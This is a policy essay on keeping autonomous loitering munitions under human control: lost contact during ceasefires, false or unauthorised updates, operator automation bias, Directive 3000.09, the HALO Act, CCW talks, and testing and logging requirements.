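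Isolation is a slower danger, and it exists even if only one side has autonomous weapons. A small risk from each weapon can make a violation likely across a whole force. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 munitions are out of contact when a ceasefire begins, and each independently has a 5% chance of attacking something before its mission ends. The chance of at least one strike after the ceasefire begins is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If making permission to attack expire cut each munition's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one strike would fall to 18%.

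The side that suffers such a strike can't easily tell whether the weapon had lost contact or the attacker deliberately broke the ceasefire. The attacker may not be able to prove which it was, because it received no video or report. If the victim retaliates and its own weapons are also out of contact, leaders on both sides may have to apologise in the first hours of a ceasefire for attacks they can't stop.

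Expiry also gives negotiators a time limit to plan around. A force whose permissions all lapse within 15 minutes can promise that its munitions will stop attacking within 15 minutes of the last renewal. If its munitions instead kept searching until their two hours ran out, it would need two hours' notice to make the same promise. The parties could set the start of the ceasefire to allow for this delay, and warn each other beforehand about any weapons that might still be active. Such a warning reveals something about where the weapons are, so commanders will be reluctant to give it, and the enemy may not believe it.

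A ceasefire agreement should also require both sides to stop jamming, preferably a little before the deadline, so that the recall order has time to arrive. A side that keeps jamming after the deadline may be blocking the order that would call off the munitions above its own troops.

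## Can the information feed itself mislead the weapon?

An order that gets through jamming can still do harm if it is false or mistaken. The Department of Defense defines a weapon's "failure" to include human error, decoys and spoofing (imitating a genuine signal) as well as degraded communications, so a weapon can fail because of the information it receives even when its data link works.

### Four faults in the same square

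A column of civilians has entered the southern half of the 10 km square, and headquarters wants the munition to stay 2 km away from the column. This simple instruction can go wrong in four ways.

An observer may make an honest mistake, such as misreading the map and reporting the column 3 km east of its true position. The edge of the exclusion zone then lies 1 km short of the people it should protect. The message is genuine, complete and properly approved, so examining it will not reveal the mistake. Checking it against other records may not help either, as the bombing in Belgrade showed. The mistake will be found only when somebody looks at the ground again.

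Merging reports can add an error that none of the observers made. Suppose observers correctly report two columns 5 km apart, but software at headquarters combines them into a single column halfway between. A 2 km zone there protects neither column, since each is 2.5 km from its centre. Staff who kept the original reports can find this error by comparing them with the merged picture.

An enemy may also supply false data deliberately. Ukraine's Delta software accepts reports from civilians, and a similar system might receive a report of refugees beside an air-defence vehicle when nobody is there. An outsider might also pose as headquarters and send the munition a false order. A good lie is consistent with everything else in the record, so staff may have little reason to doubt it except that nobody else can confirm it and that it suits the enemy.

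Finally, a genuine message may come from someone without the authority to send it. For example, an officer at a neighbouring headquarters might use his own terminal and valid codes to reopen the northern half because his troops are under fire there. His identity and his report are genuine, but he has no authority to change the munition's ROE. The ground commander in Kunduz likewise lacked the authority for the rule he relied on. Software can catch this immediately if it has a list of who may change what.

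### What the safeguards catch

Authentication confirms that a message came from someone who holds a valid secret code. An integrity check detects whether the message changed on the way. Version numbers and time stamps stop the munition from treating an old order as a new one. A message can pass all these checks and still contain wrong information.

| Safeguard | Honest error | Merging error | Deliberate false data | Sender without authority |
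|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | No | No | Catches an outsider's forgery, but not a lie that staff believed | No |
| Integrity check | No | No | Catches changes made on the way | No |
| List of who may change what | No | No | Limits what a stolen terminal can do | Yes |
| Confirmation by an independent source | Usually | Usually, if staff compare it with the merged picture | Usually, unless the enemy deceived both sources | No |
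| Comparison with onboard sensing | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |

Confirmation is the best safeguard against errors of fact, but only if the sources are independent, which they were not in the F/A-18 case. If, for illustration, one report in 20 puts a column in the wrong place, two independent reports will both be wrong about one time in 400, but two reports from the same observer will both be wrong one time in 20, however many systems they passed through.

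The munition's own sensor provides a partly independent check on the information feed. Its readings can safely add a restriction, but they are poor evidence for removing one. If the sensor detects a crowd beside a vehicle that the munition's orders allow it to attack, the munition should hold back and report the conflict. But if the sensor detects nobody inside an exclusion zone, the munition should still stay out, because the people may be indoors or under trees.

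Planners should fix some limits before launch so that no message can change them. These could include the outer boundary of the square, the target type, the end of the mission at minute 120 and the zone around the clinic. A false permission could still do serious harm by reopening the north or exposing the column, but it couldn't send the munition to a town outside the square or make it attack buses. Headquarters couldn't change these limits either, even for a good reason. The last Golden Horde test, in which a ground station sent bombs a new target in flight, would have been impossible if planners had fixed the list of targets before release.

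Investigators also need a record of which update was in force at any given time. INSS calls for a continuous archive of the system's actions, its sequence of decisions and its operators' inputs. It also says every anomaly should produce a signal that a person can recognise in time to respond.

Suppose the munition destroys a vehicle beside the column at minute 61. If the archive shows that the munition applied an exclusion in the wrong place at minute 60, investigators can compare the original reports with the merged picture to see where the error began. If the exclusion was in the right place but arrived at minute 62, the problem was delay. Without those times and reports, everyone involved could plausibly blame someone else. Headquarters has to hold a copy of the archive, because the munition destroys its own copy when it strikes.

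### What auditors have found

These safeguards work only if the force builds and maintains them properly, and official audits of American weapons give reason for concern. In 2018, GAO reported that Pentagon testers "routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities" in weapons under development (Security Today, *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports*, 2018). The findings included poor password management and unencrypted communications (ITPro, *US military weapons systems found to have vulnerabilities*).

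That audit is eight years old and covered weapons in general, so it doesn't show that any particular munition has a weak link today. But at least one cause of such weaknesses has persisted. A later GAO audit found that some weapon contracts had unclear cybersecurity requirements or none at all, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. In 2026 GAO was still recommending that the Navy issue guidance on writing such requirements into contracts, along with ways to verify that contractors had met them. A force that never specified how its munition should authenticate an order will have difficulty testing whether the munition does so.

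Authentication can also fail by rejecting genuine messages. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded one set of identification codes. A munition with outdated codes might reject a real recall order.

### Easy to restrain, hard to release

Both kinds of failure matter when designers decide how much proof should be required before the munition acts on an update. The harm from each depends on whether the update restricts or permits attacks.

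| Update | Cost of obeying a false one | Cost of ignoring a genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive: stay 2 km from this column | An enemy vehicle survives and may shoot down friendly aircraft | The munition may kill people in the column |
| Permissive: the north is open again | The munition may break the ceasefire or kill civilians | The munition misses a target it could have attacked |

Let C be the cost of missing a target, H the cost of a wrongful strike, and p the chance that an update is genuine. To keep it simple, suppose that each wrong decision leads to the cost in the table. Obeying a restriction is then the better choice when

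p > C / (C + H)

and obeying a permission is the better choice when

p > H / (C + H)

If a wrongful strike is 50 times as bad as a missed target, the munition should obey a restriction that has even a 2% chance of being genuine, but act on a permission only if it is at least 98% likely to be genuine. This supports the usual advice to accept restrictions readily and demand strong proof for permissions.

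C might be larger than H for a battery defending a city against missiles, in which case stopping its fire should require more proof than starting it.

The calculation has a serious gap even for the munition, because an enemy can influence p. Suppose the munition receives one genuine restriction during its flight and an enemy sends 30 forgeries. Each message then has about a 3% chance of being genuine, which is still above the 2% threshold, so the munition obeys them all and may have nowhere left to search. An enemy who can do this to one munition can probably do it to a hundred, and the friendly aircraft relying on them would fly into intact air defences. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a weapon disarmed by enemy spoofing has failed, even though it harmed nobody.

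Designers can reduce this danger without slowing genuine restrictions, for example by limiting how much each sender can restrict. An exclusion with a 2 km radius covers about 12.6 square km, or an eighth of the square, so four that do not overlap would close half of it. Each local unit could add two on its own but need approval from headquarters for more. A ceasefire, which closes half the square at once, would have to come from headquarters anyway, and headquarters should have the strongest authentication.

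The munition could also apply a restriction immediately and then report it to headquarters. If nobody on the staff had issued the restriction, an officer could cancel it within a minute or two. The cancellation would count as a permission, so it would need the strongest proof. If no answer came, the munition would keep the restriction.

With these measures, if a munition already stops attacking when it loses contact, an enemy would gain little more by forging restrictions than by jamming it. The main difference is that a loss of contact is obvious, while headquarters might believe for an hour that a munition disarmed by a forged order was still looking for targets. Regular reports of which orders the munition is following would remove most of that advantage.

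Some updates are restrictive in one place and permissive in another. When the column walks 2 km south, a message that moves its exclusion zone protects the new position but reopens the old one to attack. If the new position is wrong or the message is forged, the munition has removed the zone that protected the column. It is safer to treat the move as two messages, so that the munition adds the new zone at once but keeps the old one until headquarters confirms that the people have gone.

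### Can the operator catch a false picture?

An operator may notice an error that the software missed. But the operator often relies on the same merged picture and may trust it too much, a tendency known as automation bias. The opposite tendency, unwarranted distrust of a machine's advice, is called algorithm aversion. Several recent experiments have tested military participants for one or both.

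In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

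In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate the risk because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public (45.1%). The cadet figure is harder to interpret because it appears to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. It comes from 516 trials, roughly all the easier rounds in which cadets had AI advice.

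Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't prove it, since the groups also differed in sex, nationality and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often (8.5% against 4.6%) when they were told that the adviser, whether human or AI, had been extensively tested. A force should therefore tell its operators that an information feed is well tested only if that is true.

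In the Australian study *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films in which a person approached friendly troops. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those that recognition software adds, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and 81 cadets may be too few to reveal a modest effect.

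A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a close replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments. These involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of its authors, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer rather than the AI system, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study. Preferring a human source also doesn't mean a person will spot errors, since someone who distrusts the machine may still approve a strike on the wrong building when an officer recommends it.

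An earlier study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), suggests the opposite. It briefly showed 135 people a series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then asked them to recall how one had been marked. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion after they answered. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. The participants were not a military sample, and the task did not resemble a real targeting procedure.

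Part of the explanation may be that the American and Australian cadets could compare the advice with something they had just seen clearly or were still watching, while Holbrook's participants had only a doubtful memory to compare it with. If so, an operator with live video of the road is much better able to catch a false report than one who sees only symbols on a map.

Judgements about how much civilian harm to accept may be easier to sway, since there is no image to check them against. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives. The assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, and 30 cadets (48%) changed their answers. Robots and humans had almost the same effect.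 When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 changed again. The study had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway.

Adding a second operator may not help much. Oktenli describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists containing wrong automated cues. These crews followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked less before deciding. Long shifts are another problem. In an undersea detection task, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that automatic cues did not improve detection by alert operators, and that fatigue made operators more confident in their false alarms.

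Distrusting a machine protects civilians when the machine recommends a strike, but endangers them when it recommends holding fire. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down.

Errors of omission are probably the hardest for an operator to catch. If the merging software drops the column, the map shows an empty road and the operator has no advice to distrust. Kahn and colleagues could not test this kind of error with their design. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI-enabled workflows can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. Operators therefore need a map that distinguishes areas nobody has observed recently from areas somebody has checked and found empty.

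### More contact can give away a position

Live video would help the operator notice a missing column, but the munition would have to transmit it, and radio signals can reveal a transmitter's position to anyone equipped to detect them. The force may lose the munition and its mission if the enemy finds the munition this way, and people may die if the enemy finds the operator's control post. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so the defenders had one less way to detect them.

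Receiving is much safer than transmitting. A munition can receive a recall, a new exclusion or a renewed permission without sending anything, just as American submarines received scheduled broadcasts from shore. But without transmitting, it can't confirm that it has applied an update, query headquarters about a suspicious restriction or report what it is about to strike.

Short reports are a reasonable compromise. The munition could transmit only when it applied an update, found a conflict in its orders or was about to attack. Twenty half-second messages would take ten seconds of transmission in a two-hour search, compared with 7,200 seconds for continuous video. Headquarters would know which orders the munition was following, but the operator would lose the live view of the road. That loss may matter little over open sea, but a commander who gives up the video over farmland to protect the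 operators should compensate with a shorter search or another way of watching the road.

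## What do governments now require, and how is compliance checked?

An American force would have to satisfy Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, before it could field the munition over the 10 km square. The directive binds the department's staff and covers the design, testing, approval and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons.

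### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operators. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a two-hour search over farmland could comply as well as a 20-minute search over open sea, provided the commander intended it. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will keep to its limits, but the directive doesn't put a number on that confidence.

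Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit the weapon's technologies and data sources. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, also call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

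Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon both times. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Before fielding, the three officials must verify that the tests were realistic, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that a monitoring regime is in place to detect changes in its surroundings, its data inputs or the way forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

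The munition in the invented case would need both approvals, because it seeks out and attacks vehicles rather than defending against an attack. Operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed platforms or drones from incoming attack are exempt from the approvals if they fire only at equipment. The exemption makes sense for weapons that must react within seconds, and exempt weapons still have to pass tests and a legal review. But a Patriot battery that fired by itself under a crew's supervision would probably qualify, despite Patriot's record of friendly fire.

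An approved weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures make it "substantially differ" from what officials approved. As in a legal review, a new boundary would be a minor change, but a new type of target would almost certainly be a substantial one. The directive does not define "substantially", so it is less clear whether a newly trained version of the same recognition software would need a new review.

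### What the directive leaves open

The directive does not require a continuous data link. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that nobody supervises, and officials may approve them. Operators may be able to use the procedures for switching off such a weapon's functions only until launch.

The text also sets no maximum age for the information a weapon acts on, and no rules for acknowledging updates or for who may widen a weapon's permissions during a mission. If the ROE change at minute 50 and the new version can't reach the munition, the people bound by the ROE can comply only if they planned for that possibility.

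A single rule for communication links would be hard to write because the directive covers both ship defences that fire within seconds and munitions that search for hours. To give investigators something definite to check, the department could instead require each approval to state, as a good legal review does, how long the weapon may operate without contact and over what kind of ground.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

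*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) until 3 September, or 90 days, to update the directive. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished a version it has not released.

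The memorandum also orders a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so part of the new policy may stay secret. It requires an annual review of the directive. The previous revision took more than ten years, so annual reviews could close gaps much sooner, but the rules may change several times while designers develop one weapon.

The administration mainly argues that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors built autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It also wants to avoid dependence on a single supplier. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that AI can protect troops and make operations more precise, which would reduce harm to civilians.

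Although the memorandum calls for fewer checks, it also directs agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a munition that has lost contact. If the new directive applied that definition throughout a mission, it would be stricter than the 2023 text. The directive is more likely to apply the definition to a weapon's whole service life, so that correcting the software between missions would count as control.

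If forces depend on an AI system, agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a supplier from replacing the munition's recognition software without telling the force. It would also prevent a supplier that objected to a mission from switching off a model. OpenAI keeps this kind of control by hosting its models in the cloud.

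Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. For weapons that receive updates during operation, the definitions could usefully specify whether the commander's intention counts at launch or at the moment of the strike.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which tells staff how to choose targets, had already changed in April. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting predicts that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that forces need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply any. The Joint Staff said the update took several years and also gave more attention to reducing civilian harm. The prediction does not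 authorise any weapon, so the directive still determines what forces may field. Outsiders can't properly compare the doctrine with the directive because the newest public version of the doctrine dates from 2018.

### Objections in Congress

Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the 90-day deadline. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, he warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also asked six questions, including whether the group developing autonomous weapons had anyone dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

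One of Gallego's concerns is that an enemy might manipulate an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally closes its bases or airspace to American forces. Such an enemy would want the munition to attack the wrong target, whereas an enemy who forges restrictions only wants to stop it from attacking. Requiring strong proof for permissive updates would help against the first enemy, unless he spoofs the munition's sensor instead of its data link.

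Senator Adam Schiff had gone further on 8 June, when he introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (S. 4697), in the U.S. Senate. The bill would put much of the directive into law, so that a defense secretary could not remove those rules by issuing a new version. It would also add some stricter rules.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | HALO Act, as introduced |
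|---|---|---|
| Lost contact | No specific rule | A weapon on an unmanned platform may not select and engage targets that an operator had not selected |
| Widening the targets or area during a mission | Does not say who may do it | A designated commander must review it first |
| Semi-autonomous weapons exempt from senior review | Those with no mode meant to be autonomous | Those with no capability to act autonomously |
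| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Supervised weapons that engage only equipment | The same, but weapons defending bases or crewed platforms need review if the engagement zone covers dense population or essential civilian infrastructure |
| Feedback to operators | Status of the system | Status and quality of the data, in real time or nearly so |
| Records | Auditable technologies and data sources | Also target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions |
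| Testing | Realistic conditions and an adapting enemy | Also realistic civilian behaviour, and cyber tests every quarter |

The measure in the first row revives the lost-communications rule that the Pentagon dropped in 2023 and extends it to autonomous weapons. When contact fails, a weapon may not select and engage individual targets, specific groups, or "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator had not previously selected. This could mean that the munition over the square must stop, because nobody had picked out a particular vehicle, or that it may continue, because an operator had selected the type of vehicle before launch.

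The strict reading fits the rule's purpose better, because the loose one would let almost any autonomous weapon keep attacking while jammed. But a manufacturer could fairly ask why the bill mentions types of target at all if selecting a type is never enough. The drafters could settle this in one sentence. The strict reading would make some weapons less useful in combat. Michael Horowitz's robotic aircraft hunting enemy bombers, for example, would have to stop choosing targets whenever it lost contact.

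The second row follows the principle that permissions need stronger proof than restrictions. However, the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Under a literal reading, a request to reopen part of the square could go to a general responsible for a whole region. The delay would let targets escape but would not endanger the civilian column, so the fault is tolerable.

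The change for semi-autonomous weapons may matter most in practice. A munition could have autonomous software that its owner says it does not intend to use, as some loitering munitions appear to have. The directive's rules depend on what a weapon is intended to do, whereas the bill's depend on what it can do, which is easier for an inspector to check.

The HALO Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a monthly briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Schiff could therefore reintroduce the bill in a friendlier Congress.

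The annual defence authorization bill faces the same deadline. The House passed its version by four votes in July, but the Senate had not taken up its own by mid-November. Section 917 of the Senate bill would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget and authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command that uses these weapons knows which conditions to test. But its success would depend partly on getting weapons into service, which gives it a reason to test them leniently, so the Pentagon's independent test office should still judge the results.

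### Pressure to approve weapons faster

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. If Congress does not pass legislation to create the command, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities, according to the memo. The milestones Vincent lists do not include a revised Directive 3000.09, so the command could take shape before anyone outside the Pentagon knows which rules its weapons must meet.

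A separate memorandum on defences against drones describes faster approval in more detail. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

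Much of this is sensible, since repeating an identical review reveals nothing new and a base without defences is also dangerous. The memorandum also leaves the existing rules for using these systems in place. But an official who refuses a request must write down the reasons and send them to a central task force, and the announcement mentions no matching duty for an official who agrees. This makes it easier to approve a doubtful system than to refuse it. Requiring a short written reason in both cases would correct this with little extra work.

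The rule against repeat reviews also depends on recognising a material change. If reviewers approved a drone defence for use over an empty range and a commander later moves its boundary to include a busy road, the commander has clearly changed its use without changing its configuration.

### Britain, Australia and the 2023 declaration

Britain sets most of its rules for military AI in general policy. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers all the ministry's AI, including weapons, and makes named senior officers responsible for managing each system's risks throughout its life. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the ministry's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which may mean live supervision or control through limits that people set in advance.

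Under that wording, a munition with a fixed area, target type and time limit might be acceptable even without a communications link. Officials now debating whether a human must always choose the target may therefore need to change British practice more than the written policy. Specifying which contexts require live supervision would be harder, and the 2022 wording does not do so.

In 2019, Australia described its approach to the UN experts as a "system of control". Control is applied in stages, from law and design through testing, training and targeting to a review after the action, and no single stage has to provide all of it. The idea fits past failures, since most of the errors behind the attacks on Belgrade and Minab happened long before the strikes. Its weakness is that people at each stage may rely on another stage to catch mistakes, as some American staff did with Maven.

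The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. Dozens of governments have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. The declaration calls for testing throughout a system's life and for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also says states should make sure that critical safety features have not deteriorated in AI that keeps learning or is continually updated. It does not require a data link, and it creates no body to check whether governments follow it.

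### What the Geneva conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, delivered much less than campaigners wanted. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

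The conference agreed on two years of work but did not promise that the result would be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the experts' mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

The experts can still recommend a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that possibility was "not closed". In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so even a large majority cannot settle the matter there, and rules that every military power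 accepts may be modest.

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group had agreed on elements of an instrument before the conference, without deciding its legal status. The group's 2023 report shows how far it had agreed on controlling a weapon in operation. When necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the weapon's operation, and they should train and instruct its operators. Planners can set all of these limits before launch, and none of them requires anyone to supervise the weapon afterwards, send it updates or be able to deactivate it.

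Each government currently checks its own weapons. Any new instrument would also need a way to check that states comply, and the CCW is a poor model for that. Nakamitsu regretted that procedural disagreements had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention.

### Trials with late, missing and contradictory updates

A government that takes its own rules seriously can test much of what matters here. Directive 3000.09 already provides grounds for such tests, because it requires realistic trials against an adapting enemy, who can be expected to jam. It does not describe trials of updates, so testers would have to write them. For the munition over the square, they might look like this:

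| Trial | What testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Late update | Deliver the ceasefire order at minute 53, three minutes after it takes effect | The munition applies it at once, breaks off any approach in the north and records the delay |
| Missing update | Withhold the ceasefire order and all renewals | It stops attacking when its permission lapses, then follows its default behaviour |
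| Contradictory updates | After the ceasefire order, send a local unit's message that amends the old version | It keeps the ceasefire line, adds the unit's exclusion and reports the conflict |
| Updates in the wrong order | Deliver version 3 before version 2 | Version 2 does not overwrite version 3 |
| Sender without authority | Have a neighbouring headquarters reopen the north | It ignores the permission and reports it |
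| Late recall | Send a stop order at several points in the final approach | Testers find the latest moment at which stopping still works |

Testers must write down what the munition should do in each trial beforehand. Otherwise, they may be tempted to accept whatever it does as reasonable. Commanders also need the result of the last trial in a usable form, such as "a recall works until ten seconds before impact".

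Testing the munition alone would miss most of the delay, which arises before headquarters transmits anything. A full trial should measure the time from when an observer on a road sees people walking to when the munition changes its behaviour. The staff should not know that the observer's report is coming. The trial can also show whether they notice that a ceasefire document affects a weapon already in the air.

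Testers also need enough runs to detect rare errors. If the munition mishandles a given situation 1% of the time, the chance of n clean runs in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 runs. Testers therefore need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is under 1%. Twenty clean runs would show only that the rate is probably below 14%.

Few forces will launch hundreds of real munitions to test one kind of message. Five kinds of update, four link conditions and four stages of flight make 80 combinations, and testing each one 299 times would take 23,920 runs. Simulation is the only practical way to do most of these runs. Some real flights are still needed, because a simulation contains only the faults its designers thought of. They might not have thought of the improper software load that spoiled the first Golden Horde test.

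### Retesting after a software change

Successful tests show only how the tested version of the software behaves, so the directive requires testing after any further change to a weapon to make sure critical safety features still work. It calls for automated testing tools whenever feasible.

Under the directive, they should also examine a weapon's operating states and its "state transition matrix", which describes how it can move between them. The munition's states might be searching, attacking, waiting for contact and aborting. Suppose a new version lets it return from waiting to searching as soon as the link comes back, before it has downloaded the current orders. The munition may now attack in the north under the old ROE. Testing each state separately would not find this fault, because each still works as before. The directive says a change to the matrix may require new operational tests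 of the whole system.

Before fielding, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The more thoroughly they retest it, the longer a correction takes. If the 23,920 test runs used the munition's real electronics and each lasted the full two hours, a laboratory with 100 sets of equipment would need about 20 days. Engineers could start each run shortly before the update arrives, which would save most of that time but miss faults that build up during a long flight. After an urgent fix, a force could restrict the munition to open sea until all the tests were complete.

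AI makes it easier to produce software changes than to check them. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Those records would help testers work out which test results still apply to a new version of a weapon and which trials to repeat.

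Once a weapon is in service, someone has to check whether its operating conditions still resemble those it was tested in. In an October 2026 review, GAO reported that three of ten project officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Ten officials are too few to estimate how common this is, and the three may have been unaware of an existing plan. But an official who doesn't know whether monitoring will happen has probably not arranged the money, staff or data for it. The directive requires a monitoring regime before fielding for any autonomous weapon that goes through senior review, so reviewers should refuse approval if the project can't describe one.

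### Records that show which rules were in force

The directive asks for auditable data sources, and the HALO Act would add records detailed enough for a review after each engagement. Neither says explicitly that the log must show which version of the ROE the munition was applying. An extract from a useful log might read:

| Minute | What happened | Orders in force on the munition |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | Received and applied headquarters' version 2 | Version 2 |
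| 52 | Received a local unit's message amending version 1; added its exclusion and reported a conflict | Version 2, plus the exclusion |
| 55 | Found a vehicle of the right type 7 km north; did not attack because it was outside the permitted area | Version 2, plus the exclusion |
| 58 | Received and applied version 3 | Version 3 |

The entry for minute 55 would be easy to leave out because no attack took place, but most compliance consists of attacks that did not happen. From a log of strikes alone, auditors could find the restrictions' failures but could not work out how often the restrictions worked, or whether the munition was refusing targets it should have attacked.

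If the log also identifies the software version and keeps the sensor data, investigators can replay the decision by feeding the same data and orders into the same software and checking whether it reaches the same result. They can then change one input at a time. For example, they can supply the ceasefire order three minutes earlier to find out whether the delay caused the strike. For a munition that destroys itself, this works only if it transmitted enough data beforehand.

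Some of the people who read these logs should come from outside the unit that launched the weapon. An inspector general or a test office could sample ordinary missions as well as strikes that went wrong. Foreign governments will not get access to the logs, but a state could invite them to watch a trial in which testers cut the link and the munition stops attacking. That would be stronger evidence than a written promise, although a potential enemy would also learn what jamming can achieve.
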